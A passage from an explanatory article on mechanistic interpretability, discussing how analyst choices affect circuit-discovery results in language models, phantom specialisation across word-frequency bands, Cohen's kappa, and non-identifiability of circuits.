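|---|---|---|
| Measure of circuit quality | 4 | 59.4% |
| Way of disabling edges | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method for scoring edges | 6 | 70.2% |
| Quality threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
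| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The sample of prompts may matter more than the last row suggests, because two specifications with the same sample usually still differ in several other choices, any of which can change the statement. To isolate the effect of the sample, an analyst would have to compare specifications that differ only in their sample.

### What circuit size does to the result

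Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which the quality threshold determined. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1 percent of pairs still differed in which layers matter most.

This figure averages two very different groups. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges all led to the same statement. Among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, about 45 percent of equal-sized pairs led to different statements, by a calculation from Mahale's figures. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the network, so the smaller ones are closer to what researchers usually mean by a circuit.

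Circuit size also affects the measured overlap. The median Jaccard index between circuits was only 0.04, and about 1 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8. But nearly a quarter of all pairs consist of a circuit with 10 edges and one with at least 5,000. Such a pair can't have a Jaccard index above 0.002, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one.

Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with randomly drawn ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27.5 percent of pairs of discovered circuits produced statements that disagreed, compared with 42.3 percent of pairs of random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about the network, though not enough for a reliable filing. When all sizes are pooled, the random circuits produce more consistent statements than the discovered ones, with 67.7 percent of pairs disagreeing. This pooled comparison is misleading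 because a random set of 1,000 edges touches every component in the network and so always produces the same statement.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. Comprehensiveness, one of the four quality measures, lost 0.3 percent of its specifications to discards, while the other three lost between 63 and 78 percent. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52 percent of the results instead of the planned 25, and a different threshold rule could raise or lower the overall rate of disagreement.

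Some of the specifications may also combine options in ways that are hard to defend, even though each option has appeared in a published tool. The 10-edge circuits, about a third of the results, were right on only about 51 percent of prompts. A careful analyst would probably reject a circuit that inaccurate. Mahale's figures do not show how much disagreement would remain among circuits that met a minimum accuracy.

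### Different circuits, one mechanism

A more basic objection is that two different circuits can describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and must continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control set that mixed all four. They found three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in all.

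The circuits came from ACDC, which removes edges one at a time as long as the output stays close to the full model's. At first sight, the results suggested that the models handle rare and common words differently, because in every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them.

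Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges do by adding the edges found in only one condition to those common to all five. The added edges improved accuracy on other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as on the condition where they were found. Edges that did something special for rare words would have improved accuracy mainly on rare words. Only about 1 percent of the added edges appeared in all three searches for their condition, so most were products of the search.

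Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of a circuit's accuracy, except in the smallest model. When the researchers replaced the activations at the point of prediction with those from a prompt in another band, the output followed the replacement at least 94 percent of the time in all but the smallest model. This supports a shared mechanism only if the swap comes before the network has computed the answer, since a later swap would just transfer the answer. The researchers call the pattern phantom specialisation.

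They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, then disabled components to confirm that the two rules used different parts of the network. The tests found differences in both structure and function.

The evaluation method can hide how much a circuit depends on data and settings. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. For the edges common to all conditions in the largest model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. An analyst who evaluates circuits this way may believe that a few edges explain a behaviour when the rejected edges produce much of it.

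### Mahale's answer

If all of Mahale's circuits described one mechanism, much of the disagreement would be about wording. Mahale replies that the circuits do not behave alike. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3 percent of prompts, but circuits with unrelated errors would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.015, so one circuit's failure on a prompt gave almost no information about whether another would fail on it. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

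This correction also weakens a supporting result in the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. They report that in every model except the smallest, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples. The circuits' average accuracy in those models was between 88 and 96 percent. Two circuits with the same accuracy in that range and unrelated errors would agree on about 79 to 92 percent of examples. The raw agreement is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism, and the case for one depends on the experiments in which the researchers moved edges and activations between conditions.

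A kappa near zero does not prove that the mechanisms differ either. Mahale's smallest circuits were right about half the time, so their successes may be mostly noise. Two noisy versions of the same mechanism would have unrelated errors. Even accurate circuits could fail on different prompts because the analysts disabled the rest of the network in different ways. To show that the mechanisms differ, a researcher would need to run transfer tests like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues on accurate circuits from different specifications.

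The two findings can both be true. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method with one rule for setting its threshold, and nearly all their circuits recovered most of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and kept many poor circuits. A difference between two edge lists may be harmless in the first case and serious in the second, and an analyst cannot tell which case applies from the edge lists alone.

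### When several circuits are correct

More prompts would make the scores more stable, but they would not identify a unique circuit if more than one fits the network. For example, if a network computes an answer along two separate paths and either is sufficient, then the first path, the second path and the two together are three circuits with no error. This is non-identifiability, one of the four problems that Méloux and colleagues distinguished in their work on null networks.

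An earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), by Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard, found that even networks small enough to search exhaustively can have many valid explanations. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the researchers trained networks on logical functions, then either looked for a circuit and an algorithm that it carries out, or proposed an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Both approaches led to many valid answers. A network could contain several circuits with no error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

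An exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so researchers test one proposed circuit at a time. Two basic requirements are sufficiency (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour) and necessity (the behaviour disappears without the circuit). In the example with two paths, each path is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the other can take over. Similarly, when researchers disable important attention heads in real models, other heads sometimes compensate by contributing more.

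*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turned the requirements for a circuit into formal tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite it as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. A circuit whose edges are important can still fail the necessity test if the model has a backup path.

Passing both tests does not make a circuit unique. In the copying study, every circuit did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size, but this is an easy comparison because a random set may not connect the input to the output. The test of necessity was harder. Disabling the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to less than half a percent in the other six. Yet in the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. Each circuit could pass the test of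 necessity because disabling it also disabled the edges it shared with the others.
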